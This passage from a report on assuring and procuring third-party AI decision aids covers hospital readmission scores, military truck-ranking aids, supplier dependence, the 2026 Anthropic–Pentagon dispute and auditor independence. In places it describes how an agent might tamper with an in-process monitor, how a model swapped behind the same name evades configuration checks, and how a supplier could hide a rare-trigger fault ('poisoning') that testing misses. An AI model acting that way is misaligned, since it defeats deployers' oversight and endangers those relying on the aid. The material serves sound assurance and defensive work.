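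KYA also gives each agent a trust score, which starts at 50 and falls by 3 for each attempt to use a forbidden tool and by 10 for each data leak. An agent is categorised as "blocked" when its score falls below 15, which takes 12 such attempts or 4 leaks. But the gate is designed to rule on each action without using the record of earlier misbehaviour, so that past faults do not stop legitimate work. This is reasonable for a gate that judges each action by itself. It would not suit the readmission score, because nobody can judge a single label in advance, and the past record is nearly all the evidence the hospital has.

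KYA has two other limits for a deployer that doesn't trust its vendor. Its core runs in the same process as the agent, so an agent that gained control of the process might be able to tamper with the core. KYA detects changes to an agent's configuration by comparing 18 settings, including the model's name, so it would miss a different model that the provider put behind the same name. The deployer needs test cases to detect that change.

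### When the layer itself goes wrong

A separate layer can also make mistakes. In the network simulation, a fault in one tool also lowered the scores of the tools that depended on it. This method caught 92 percent of the tools that had really been affected, but 32 percent of the restrictions were on tools that still worked. An unnecessary restriction does little harm if the fallback is good, but if the fallback is much worse than the aid, the layer can do more harm than the faults it prevents. The hospital should therefore count wrong restrictions as carefully as wrong labels.

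A simpler layer is likely to contain fewer mistakes. KYA has more than 50 modules and about 20 risk factors, with weights that Quadri set largely by expert judgement. The hospital's rule needs two counts for each type of patient, one percentile, and one comparison. Someone who did not write it could check the whole program in an afternoon, which is much closer to what Anderson had in mind.

Separate software does not help if both systems use the same faulty data. Suppose the low-risk label is right 88 percent of the time, but the record system misses a quarter of all returns because some patients receive a new number when they come back. The label will then appear to be right 91 percent of the time, and with enough cases the aid will pass. The hospital can check a sample of outcomes against a source independent of the record system, such as insurance claims or calls to patients.

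The layer adds only a few milliseconds of delay, which makes no difference to a list of telephone calls. A breakdown matters more, and the hospital needs to decide separately for each aid what should happen if the layer stops working. The call list can switch to the fallback at once. But suppressing every sepsis alert could lead to a death, so it may be better to let those alerts through with a warning that the check is not running.

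A hospital that buys its trust layer takes on a new vendor and must ask the same questions about silent updates and hidden formulas. Open-source software helps because the hospital can inspect the code and keep running it if the company closes. The hospital should also store the log and the rule in ordinary files that it can read without the product. Large institutions, such as defence ministries, can build and own the layer themselves.

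### Staff who accept everything or ignore everything

The rule controls when the nurse may rely on the aid, but it doesn't ensure that she does so sensibly. Tate therefore counts a system as trustworthy only if the people who work with it will reliably use it correctly. He cites AI systems for reading medical images that helped doctors find more cancers in controlled experiments. In ordinary practice, the systems raised costs without improving detection, and in some cases patients did worse. One explanation is that people behave differently when they know they are in an experiment.

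The deployer should therefore measure reliance during ordinary work, using the log. Suppose the nurse reviews 200 labels, of which 180 are right and 20 are wrong. She accepts 171 of the right ones and 19 of the wrong ones:

| | Right labels | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse accepts | 171 | 19 |
| Nurse overrules | 9 | 1 |

She accepts right and wrong labels at the same rate, 95 percent, so her review does nothing to separate them, even though the high rate might look like healthy confidence in a good aid. She corrects one error and introduces nine, which raises the number of wrong decisions from 20 to 28. The hospital could give her better information, such as the patient's own account of how things are at home, or stop asking her to review the labels.

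The opposite problem also shows up in the log. If the nurse calls low-risk patients just as often as everyone else, the permission has no effect, however reliable the label is. She may have good reasons, so it is worth asking her why before sending her for training.

Jacovi and colleagues distinguish trust caused by a system's real abilities from trust caused by something else, such as an attractive screen. They suggest measuring people's trust, making the system better or worse, and measuring again. If trust hardly changes, it did not depend on how well the system works.

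A hospital can do this with old cases whose outcomes it knows, but should not do it with live patients. It could give nurses 40 old cases with the aid's real labels and another 40 with a quarter of the labels reversed, without saying which set is which. Nurses who accept as many labels in the second set as in the first are not checking them in any useful way. The hospital should then not count their review as a safeguard in its assurance case.

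## Dependence on suppliers and national control

An institution can own the layer that decides when to rely on an aid and still depend on other companies for the aid itself. Suppose a defence ministry buys an aid that reads mechanics' notes and ranks army trucks by how soon each needs an inspection. The ministry signs one contract, but the ranking depends on a chain of suppliers.

### The links behind one aid

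A software company trained the base model, a language model that can read ordinary text. A contractor then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on old repair notes. When a new note arrives, the aid retrieves passages from repair manuals and adds them to the model's input. The surrounding program uses hundreds of free software libraries and runs in a commercial data centre. The integrator is the company that combined these parts and sold the result.

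| Link | What an outsider can verify | What usually stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | How it behaves in tests and, if the weights are public, that the file is the published one | What data the company trained it on |
| Fine-tuning | How test results differ before and after | Whether someone planted misleading notes in the training data |
| Retrieved data | Which manuals the aid can reach, how old they are and who can edit them | Whether the aid will find the right passage for an unusual fault |
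| Software libraries | Names, versions and published flaws | Flaws that nobody has published |
| Cloud host | With secure hardware, which program ran | Whether the host will still offer the service next year |
| Integrator | How the finished aid performs | Who its subcontractors are, unless it names them |

An assessor who can swap one part at a time can often find the supplier responsible for a fault. If the aid starts to rank trucks with worn brakes too low, the assessor can rerun the same notes with last month's manuals. If the old ranking returns, the new manuals caused the problem. An assessor who receives only the finished ranking from the integrator can detect the fault but may not be able to trace it to a supplier.

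### Component lists and signatures

A software bill of materials lists the components of a program and their versions. An AI bill of materials adds the models and datasets. When someone publishes a flaw in a library, the ministry can search the list and find out within minutes whether the truck aid uses that library.

The list contains only what the supplier declared. The ministry can check part of it by scanning the installed files for libraries that the supplier left out. It can't check whether the training data is fully listed, because nobody has a reliable way to recover a full list of datasets from a model's weights.

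Signed provenance records show where a file came from. The supplier calculates a hash, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes, and signs it with a secret key. The ministry recalculates the hash and checks the signature. If the hash matches and the signature is valid, the file has not changed since the holder of the key signed it.

The supplier can also sign a statement about how it made the file, for example that it trained a model on a particular dataset. The signature shows who made the statement, but the statement may still be false. A signed file can be harmful too. In 2020 attackers inserted malicious code into SolarWinds' network software before the company signed the updates and sent them to customers.

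Esposito, Marchesi and colleagues (2026), in *Sovereign-by-Design*, propose anchoring such records in a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can rewrite unnoticed. This would stop a supplier from altering the records after an accident, but it would not correct an entry that was false from the start. Esposito and colleagues accept that a blockchain does not replace ordinary audits, and their paper presents the design without testing it.

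### A British framework from 2024

Inventories are more useful if someone has to act on the gaps in them. Powell and Oswald (2024) proposed a way to require this in *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security*, published by the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. They interviewed 28 people from government, industry and academia and held a workshop with 11 industry representatives.

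The framework has four parts: a standard document called a system card, guidance on what counts as good evidence, training for the people who review it, and contract terms that make suppliers disclose more. Ideally, the supplier and the security agency fill in the card together, and different people then assess it. The card names the organisation responsible for each stage of the aid's development, with a contact person. It also covers the origin of the data, hardware, computing capacity, models and complete system.

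If a supplier will not disclose something, the agency can try to require it by contract. Otherwise, it fills in what information it can and decides whether to accept the remaining risk. For the truck aid, the ministry might accept not knowing the base model's training data, because mechanics would notice many bad rankings. It might not accept this for an aid that selects people for surveillance. Powell and Oswald leave the agency to decide how much risk is acceptable, and some of their interviewees doubted that government had enough staff with the skills to judge the evidence.

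The framework was a proposal, and it mainly recommended that agencies and suppliers try it on real systems. Two of its ideas are especially relevant to later disputes with suppliers. The card records how "load-bearing" an aid is across the organisation, which an agency needs to know before it can remove the aid. The suggested contract terms require dated copies of a system to be kept, so that investigators can examine the version that caused harm.

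### How the United States tests Chinese models

A foreign company may have no reason to fill in a card. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has therefore tested several Chinese models itself. The companies publish these models' weights, so an evaluator can run them without the makers' help.

CAISI's tests use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks in areas such as programming and cybersecurity. To combine them, it uses item response theory, according to its report on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. This method estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together, from the record of which models solved which tasks. In its simplest form:

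Chance of solving a task = 1 / (1 + 10^((difficulty − ability)/400))

On the scale CAISI used for the Chinese model Kimi K3, 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. A model that solves half the tasks of a given difficulty would solve 91 percent of them with 400 more points, and 64 percent with 100 more.

| Model | Main finding |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's models, 2025 | Behind US models in performance, cost, security and adoption |
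| Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | The most capable Chinese model at its release |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About eight months behind the leading models |
| Kimi K3, 2026 | Further through a simulated cyberattack than any earlier open-weight model compared, but behind the leading US models |

The earlier finding on cost did not hold for DeepSeek V4. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reported that the model was cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. It ranged from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive, so a buyer would need to know which benchmark was closest to its own work.

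British and American agencies jointly tested Kimi K3 on a simulated company network. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the model reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. The later steps need more work and knowledge, so the gap between 17 and 28.5 is larger than it looks. The agencies concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

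CAISI based its overall cyber score for Kimi K3 on a single benchmark with 41 tasks and warned that the score was less certain than other models' scores. If a model solves about half of 41 equally hard tasks, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points, or roughly 100 points on CAISI's scale.

The evaluations are also less independent than they may seem. For GLM-5.2, CAISI used the developer's results alongside its own tests. CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, which has an interest in the success of American companies, so a buyer in another country has reason to repeat the most important tests. There are also doubts about CAISI's capacity. In a letter to the department, Congressman Ro Khanna (2026) criticised it for leaving CAISI without a leader while Chinese models advanced quickly.

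General benchmarks can help the ministry choose which models to try on its own records, but they do not measure how well a model would rank trucks. The US government is also moving toward using evaluations in AI purchasing, as NIST, CAISI's parent agency, lists an agreement under which CAISI will support evaluations when federal agencies buy AI.

### What open weights change

With the model's weights on its own computers, the ministry can run as many tests as it can afford without showing the maker the questions. It can keep one version for years, and the maker can't update that copy or switch it off. The ministry loses some of these benefits if it rents an open model from a hosting company, which may run an altered version.

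The ministry may still not know what data the model was trained on or whether it contains a deliberately hidden fault. The maker may also keep its next model closed, leaving the ministry with one that gradually falls behind. A model eight months behind the best is probably good enough to rank trucks, but perhaps not to find flaws in military software before an enemy does.

Running a model domestically also requires processors, electricity and staff. Esposito and colleagues describe a trade-off between control and capability, since a state that allows only models on its own infrastructure may lose access to the best closed models.

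### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute over a closed model in 2026 showed how much a supplier's terms can matter to a state. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military users prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which the AI could choose and attack targets by itself. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two.

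The Pentagon argued that the law and the elected government should set the limits of military operations, and that a supplier with its own limits would hold a veto. It also feared that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, but argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. Anthropic offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

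On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving some agencies up to six months to phase them out. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged both designations, and two courts reached opposite results. The table compares the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) with the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

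| | California court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, for national security systems | Section 4713, for federal information technology |
| Risk covered | "An adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product |
| Was there such a risk? | No, the Pentagon had no basis to suspect covert sabotage | Yes, the Pentagon had "ample support" for its conclusion |
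| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for its criticism | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Fair procedure | Anthropic should have had a hearing first | Anthropic had prompt notice and a fair chance to respond |
| Result | Judgment for Anthropic on most claims | Exclusion upheld, 2 to 1 |

The broader wording of section 4713 explains part of the difference, but the courts also interpreted similar facts differently. The D.C. Circuit gave weight to incidents in which Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped it from doing what government users asked. The California court considered one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and noted that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked to fix the problem.

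The courts also took different views of a disagreement about Claude's use in a military operation. The D.C. Circuit considered that the disagreement left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform when needed. The California court, apparently discussing the same episode, found that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use but that the company had done nothing to stop it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also told the Pentagon that the company did not object.

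The technical evidence in the California case is directly relevant to what an assessor could have tested. Anthropic could not see, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. To update Claude, it had to supply a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested before approving. The government then argued that the real danger was a future model that Anthropic had deliberately "poisoned".

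Testing before deployment would reduce that danger but could not eliminate it, because a supplier could hide a fault behind a rare trigger. Any supplier could do this, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Anthropic differed only in how far the Pentagon trusted it. The California court found no evidence to justify treating the company as a likely saboteur, and noted that officials had kept negotiating with it after the designation. The majority in the D.C. Circuit held that balancing the risks was up to the president and the secretary of war, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026).

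The September ruling left the exclusion under section 4713 in place. The computer industry association CCIA objected in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling increased uncertainty for contractors. On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposed companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 20 November Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably rehear the case. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal the August ruling.

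### Decision sovereignty

The dispute prompted Wei and Shu's *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026), which examines how a state can use a company's model without letting the company shape the state's decisions. The paper defines decision sovereignty as control over six elements, shown here for the truck aid.

| Element | What the ministry controls |
|---|---|
| Policy | Which decisions the ranking may influence |
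| Routing | Which model reads a note, and when a mechanic reads it instead |
| Version | When to install a new model or return to an old one |
| Constraint | Which uses to forbid, and which cases go to a senior officer |
| Audit | The records of what each model received and produced |
| Action | Who gives final approval to take a truck off the road |

Having a person approve each decision protects only the last step. If the supplier's model never lists a certain type of truck, the officer who approves the list can't select that type.

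Wei and Shu describe five ways a supplier can shape decisions without having any formal authority:

- It can build its own policy into the model's refusals or the terms of service.
- It can release a new version that makes different errors or refuses different requests.
- It can gain bargaining power from the possibility of withdrawing the service or raising the price.
- It can keep information that the user would need to explain an output.
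- Over time, staff may come to treat the product's limits as normal and stop asking for anything else.

None of these requires bad intentions. The last is the hardest to notice because it happens without anyone making a decision that an auditor could find in the records.

They propose a design with six layers, in which the state owns the rules and can replace the models. When a mechanic's note arrives, the input layer records where it came from. One or more models in the analytical layer then estimate how urgent the repair is and answer in a common format. An orchestration layer, which the ministry owns, chooses between models and switches to a fallback if one is unavailable. A review layer applies the ministry's own rules, for example that a mechanic must check every ambulance. An officer authorises any action, and an audit layer records each step so that the ministry can undo a bad change.

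The common format makes a model replaceable. If one model grades urgency from 1 to 5 and another writes a paragraph, the ministry translates both answers into its own scale before any other program uses them. The rest of the system then does not depend on any one supplier's format.

Wei and Shu state that their argument is conceptual. They did not build or test a system, and they list ways to measure decision sovereignty as future work. Their design is the public version of a method whose internal workings they keep secret, so outsiders can't assess that method either.

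The design also gives less control over refusals than the table suggests. The ministry can send a refused request to another model, but its orchestration layer can't remove a refusal that the supplier trained into the first model. If every suitable model refuses, the ministry will have to give the task to a person or to a model it can retrain.

A supplier's limits on use may also contain useful information. Anthropic, for example, defended its ban on lethal autonomous warfare partly as a judgement about what Claude could do reliably. A ministry that wants to set its own limits should still ask why the supplier set different ones and test whether the reason is sound.

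### Which supplier risks tests can reveal

Wei and Shu suggest judging a military system by whether the mission can continue if one supplier changes its policy, withdraws or fails certification. An outside assessor can answer only a small part of that question by querying the aid.

| Risk | What testing reveals | What else the ministry needs |
|---|---|---|
| The aid ranks some trucks badly | The error rate for each type of truck | A rule for when to ignore the aid |
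| The model refuses legitimate requests | How often the current version refuses realistic ones | Another model or a person |
| Someone has hidden a fault | Common triggers, but perhaps not rare ones | Limits on what the aid can do by itself |
| The next version is worse | Nothing until it arrives | The right to keep the old version |
| The supplier withdraws or changes its terms | Nothing | A tested substitute and a notice period |
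| A government orders the ministry to stop | Nothing | The same substitute, from an unaffected supplier |

In 2026, US agencies lost access to Claude because of an order from their own president. An ally that relied on an American contractor could lose a model in the same way, even if it had no dispute with the supplier.

### Exit drills and substitutes

The removal of Claude was an example of an unplanned exit. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access on the day of the order, and by the end of the following week Anthropic's models were no longer available at the Treasury. The Pentagon gave its units 180 days. Three days after the order, the health department told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which an agency should do before it needs to leave a supplier.

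In an exit drill, an institution works without its main supplier for a limited time. The ministry could start by listing every office that uses the truck ranking, including any that copied it into a spreadsheet. It could then test a substitute on past notes. Suppose 60 of 1,000 trucks broke down within a month. The main aid had ranked 48 of them among its 200 most urgent, and the substitute would have ranked 42 among its own 200. If the ministry can inspect only 200 trucks, it would miss six more breakdowns with the substitute, and it can decide whether that is tolerable for a few weeks.

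Next, one depot uses the substitute for a week. The ministry measures how long the switch takes, which reports stop working and how many trucks wait for an inspection. The substitute also needs its own alert threshold. In a later drill, the mechanics should rank the trucks without any model, because they will lose that skill if they never use it.

All this costs money. The ministry has to adapt the substitute to its data, test each new version and pay for computing capacity that it may never need. A simple rule is to keep the substitute ready if:

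p × (L₀ − L₁) > C

Here p is the chance of losing the main supplier in a given year, L₀ is the loss without a substitute, L₁ is the loss with one, and C is the yearly cost of keeping the substitute ready. If L₀ is $3 million, L₁ is $500,000 and C is $150,000, the substitute is worthwhile when p is above 6 percent. Nobody can measure p precisely for a political dispute, but the ministry can judge whether it seems higher or lower than 6 percent. The ministry may also pay more for a substitute because an interruption during a war would do far more harm than the average one.

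A second supplier adds less protection if it relies on the same companies as the first. Suppose each of two suppliers has a 5 percent chance of withdrawing in a given year. If the withdrawals are independent, the chance of losing both that year is 0.25 percent. But if both use a cloud host that has a 2 percent chance of cutting off the ministry, the chance of losing both rises to more than 2 percent. Before paying for the second supplier, the ministry should therefore check both suppliers' component lists for a shared host or base model.

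## Rights to test and publish, and who pays the assessor

An institution can check an aid only if the law and its contracts let it run tests. Other users of the aid benefit only if the institution may publish the results. An assessor who is free to test and publish may still soften a finding if the vendor is paying.

### Laws and contracts that restrict testing

Terms of service often forbid fake accounts, automated queries or any testing at all. US researchers feared that breaking such terms was a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which prohibits access to a computer "without authorization". In Sandvig v. Barr, researchers challenged the law because they wanted to create fake profiles on job websites to test the sites' algorithms for discrimination. According to ACLU of D.C.'s *Sandvig v. Barr*, a federal court ruled in March 2020 that merely breaking a consumer website's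 terms is not a crime under the CFAA.

The court then dismissed the case as moot. *Another Court Significantly Limits the Scope of Criminal CFAA* (2020), on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that the court, as a result, did not decide whether the First Amendment protects such research. The researchers appealed because no court order stopped the government from prosecuting them. In 2021 the Supreme Court also read the CFAA narrowly, holding in Van Buren v. United States that a person who is allowed to use a database does not violate it by using the database for a forbidden purpose. The Court left open whether a contract can limit access in the way a password does.

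An assessor who enters invented patients through the hospital's own account is therefore probably not committing a federal crime, but the vendor can still close the account or sue. DisputeSoft's *Studying Algorithmic Bias Using Fake Online Accounts Does Not Violate the CFAA* reports that the Sandvig court warned of civil lawsuits to enforce terms of service.

Copyright law matters mainly to an assessor who wants to extract a model from installed software. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing a technical lock on a copyrighted work, and the Librarian of Congress considers exemptions every three years. One exemption covers good-faith security research. In October 2024 the Librarian refused another for research on bias in generative AI, largely because the obstacles were account bans and terms of service, which an exemption would not remove. The next round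 is due in 2027.

Trade secrecy lets a vendor refuse to explain its formula, but does not by itself stop anyone from studying the outputs. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 treats reverse engineering as lawful, so an assessor may fit a surrogate model to the outputs unless a contract forbids it. In State v. Loomis (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider scores from COMPAS, whose formula is secret, if the judges received a written warning about the secrecy and other limits. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, leaving the ruling in place.

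Privacy law restricts use of the outcome data. Under the US health privacy rule, HIPAA, a hospital may analyse its own records to improve care, and may hire an outside assessor under a contract that protects the data. An independent researcher usually needs the patients' permission, a waiver from a review board, or records without identifying details. The simplest method of removing those details reduces every date to the year, so the researcher could not tell which patients returned within 30 days. The hospital can mark those patients before it removes the dates, or share a "limited data set", which keeps the dates but requires a signed agreement.

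### Clauses against publication, and safe harbours

A contract may let a hospital test an aid but forbid it to share the results. For certified health-record software, a federal rule limits such clauses (eCFR, *§ 170.403 Communications*). Developers may not restrict communication about subjects such as the software's usability, interoperability and security, or users' experiences with it. They may still restrict disclosures about parts of the software that users do not see, which could include a score's formula.

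ONC's *The Communications Condition of Certification* (2022) explains that the condition applies only to certified products. Epic likewise tells customers that the condition covers Epic's certified applications and the listed subjects. It may therefore not protect a hospital that buys its readmission score from a separate, uncertified company. ONC's deregulatory rule, finalised in October 2026, changes several other conditions of certification, but its table of contents lists no change to this one.

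A safe harbour is a promise, in law or in a vendor's terms, not to punish testers who follow agreed rules. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* notes that software security already has legal protections and rewards for outsiders who find flaws, while general-purpose AI does not. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends safe harbours for good-faith research if auditors follow established practice. Until such laws exist, a deployer can negotiate the same protection for its own assessor.

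### What to secure at purchase

The October rule ends the model cards and the vendors' duty to manage the risks of predictive tools, Pennic reports. Most of the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, so US hospitals will soon depend more on their contracts.

The agency argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards and that compliance discouraged investment. According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of public comments opposed the change, and some commenters replied that the cards' real readers were the committees that buy and supervise AI. That reply is persuasive, because a committee needs validation results before it buys a tool, even if clinicians never read them. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to require by contract that vendors supply the same 31 facts, and supply them again with every update.

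A hospital could also ask for these terms:

| Right | Possible contract term | Problem it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Log ownership | The hospital owns all scores, inputs and version numbers, and may export them at any time | The vendor keeps the only record, or saves only the alerts |
| Test access | The hospital and its assessor may enter invented cases, unannounced, in the same version that staff use | The vendor prepares for the test |
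| Notice of updates | The vendor gives 30 days' notice of any change to the model, inputs or thresholds | Old test results no longer apply and nobody knows |
| Rollback | The previous version stays available for 90 days | A worse version arrives and the hospital has to use it |
| Sharing results | The hospital may publish its findings and give them to other customers | Every hospital has to discover the same fault |

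The right to roll back an update is probably the hardest to obtain, because a vendor that runs one version for all its customers would have to maintain two. The right to delay an update may be a workable compromise. The contract should also include a remedy if the vendor breaks a term, such as letting the hospital leave without a penalty.

Records of staff decisions are as valuable as records of scores. In 2026 Medicare was testing AI-assisted approval of treatments in six states. *Nonalgorithmic* describes records of the test that the Electronic Frontier Foundation obtained through a lawsuit. In Texas the AI approved 62 percent of requests, and human review raised the figure to 84 percent, so reviewers approved about 58 percent of the requests that the AI had not. An outsider would especially want to see this 58 percent figure because the vendors earned part of their pay from savings on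 denials.

### What vendors disclose when governments ask

Asking a vendor to describe its own product is easy, but the answers may not help much. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines the "FactSheet", a form that the GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 US public bodies, gives to AI vendors. The form has 23 open-ended questions about matters such as training data, performance and intended use.

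The researchers interviewed 19 people, nine on the vendors' side and ten from public agencies. They collected 39 completed forms, and two researchers scored the answers from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (substantive disclosure). Answers about intended use and its limits scored best, with 16 forms receiving the top score. For training data, 22 forms received the lowest score. One vendor wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images".

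Of the 39 forms, 21 gave no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned a measure without giving a number. Some of the forms with results gave a figure that nobody could interpret, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". No vendor reported results on a public dataset, so buyers could not compare products.

The interviews suggest why. Many vendors treated the form as advertising, partly because the coalition publishes completed forms in a searchable list. They also feared that competitors would get their answers through public records laws. Other vendors had built their products on another company's model and did not know what data it was trained on. Among buyers, some officials wanted more technical detail, while one said they did not care about the programming, only whether the product solved the problem.

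Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the form is useful for starting a conversation but should not be the sole basis for certifying a product. They did not test any of the products, so they cannot say whether vendors that disclose more sell better aids. A vendor that leaves an answer blank may still have results and share them privately. A buyer can find out by asking for the test data, the number of cases and the error rate before signing.

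### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes some of this compulsory for "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education, policing and emergency patient triage.

| | Vendor | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Manage risks, document the system, and state its accuracy and limits | Assess the effect on people's rights (public bodies and some companies) |
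| Records | Build in automatic logging | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that a person can oversee it | Assign trained staff with the authority to intervene |
| During use | Monitor performance and report serious incidents | Follow the instructions, watch for problems, and suspend use if there is a serious risk |

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) cites Articles 26, 72 and 73 of the EU AI Act for the duties that apply while a system is in use, and notes that the United States has no general requirement for deployers to monitor their systems. It gives August 2026 as the expected start date for the duties on high-risk systems, but an amendment has since postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses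 listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

Even then, the Act will not guarantee an independent test. For most of the listed uses, vendors assess their own compliance. Regulators can demand documents and data, and in some cases source code, but the Act gives outside researchers no similar right. A European deployer therefore has reason to negotiate its own test access now.

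### Payment, selection and publication

An assessor's independence depends on who pays, who chooses the assessor and who decides what to publish.

| Who pays | Advantage | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Can offer deep access and has a direct use for a good report | Can hire a more lenient assessor next time |
| Deployer | Holds the outcome data and suffers if the aid is bad | May not want to admit to a bad purchase |
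| State | Can compel access and pay for tests that no company wants | May favour domestic companies or its own programmes |
| Philanthropy | Can support research that would not earn money | Donors may have a stake in the policy or the market |

*The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, an essay on New York's law for advanced AI, argues that a developer has significant leverage over findings if it pays the assessor and decides whether to rehire it. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* says small assessors are especially exposed to this leverage because they may depend on the companies whose products they evaluate.

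Charitable funding can still involve conflicts of interest. AVERI, a nonprofit that campaigns for audits of advanced AI, lists the AI Underwriting Company among its funders, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). That company has its own AI certification, so it could gain if audits became common. AVERI has also received donations from current and former staff of AI companies. The donors are public, so readers can at least take them into account.

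Selective publication can mislead even if every assessor is honest. Suppose an aid should fail, and each competent assessor has a 10 percent chance of passing it by mistake. A vendor that hires five assessors separately and publishes only favourable reports has a 41 percent chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of getting at least one. A public register that lists every assessment before it begins would show which reports are missing.

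*Frontier AI Auditing*, whose lead author founded AVERI, proposes that auditors also disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms and wait for a period before moving between auditing and industry jobs. A separate body would inspect the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. In Europe, the think tank interface wants the EU's AI Office to accredit assessors and public grants to help them get started. On a smaller scale, a hospital can protect the assessor's independence by having its safety committee, rather than the department that bought the aid, choose the assessor and promise in advance to publish the findings.

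### The 2026 proposals

Most of this year's proposals concern the developers of the most advanced models. Many rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that check AI systems against standards. Fathom, the nonprofit that promotes the idea, explains in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that the government would set safety standards and license the IVOs. Companies that chose to be verified would gain "legal clarity" in return.

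| Proposal | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (US House) | Require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs | Introduced in July, not law by early December |
| SB 813 (California) | Protect developers from some lawsuits if they met a private body's standards | Failed this session |
| Connecticut pilot | Let the state approve up to five IVOs, whose certification would help companies in court | Enacted in spring |
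| White House accord | Commit developers to outside audits or evaluations | Released on 29 September |

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, which describes the three legislative measures, objects that developers would typically choose and pay the IVOs. It proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, because insurers would lose their own money if they misjudged a risk. This would give insurers a reason to judge risks carefully, but only for harms that lead to claims. A patient who doesn't get a useful phone call because of an inaccurate readmission score will probably never know, and so won't make a claim that the insurer would have to pay.

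Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, writes that the White House accord does not define who may carry out an assessment or what independence requires. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from a rule requiring accredited assessors. The criticism is still sound, because without those definitions a developer could satisfy the accord by hiring the firm that designed its safeguards.

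In September Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies such as Anthropic, with broad access and the right to publish. Krywko reports two objections in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, fears that evaluators would become friends with the staff and find it harder to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, a law professor who also directs a consultancy, is wary of Anthropic's right to redact sensitive material, although Amodei says the company could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. A neutral referee who sees the full text could settle disputes about redactions.

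A legal duty to audit can also achieve little if it is too narrow. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites a 2021 New York City law on hiring tools, which seems to have had little effect on employers. The law's main measure compares how often a tool selects people from different groups, so a tool could do well on it and still be bad at identifying good candidates.

None of these measures would help the hospital much. The FRONTIER Act, for example, covers only the largest developers of advanced AI, so the maker of a readmission score would not have to hire an assessor.

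### Why vendors limit access

One vendor told Kuehnert and colleagues that its methods were "our edge", and others feared that detailed documents would help competitors copy their products. The risk of copying is a good reason not to publish a formula, but a weak reason to prohibit tests that use only inputs and outputs. If an assessor needs the formula, *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests showing it to a few people on the company's premises under a confidentiality agreement, as companies already do for financial auditors and potential buyers.

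Disclosure may also expose an honest vendor to lawsuits. Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that a company that documents its product's weaknesses helps competitors and plaintiffs find them, a risk that companies can avoid by staying silent. This is a reason to require every vendor to report the same facts, so that candid vendors are no longer at a disadvantage.

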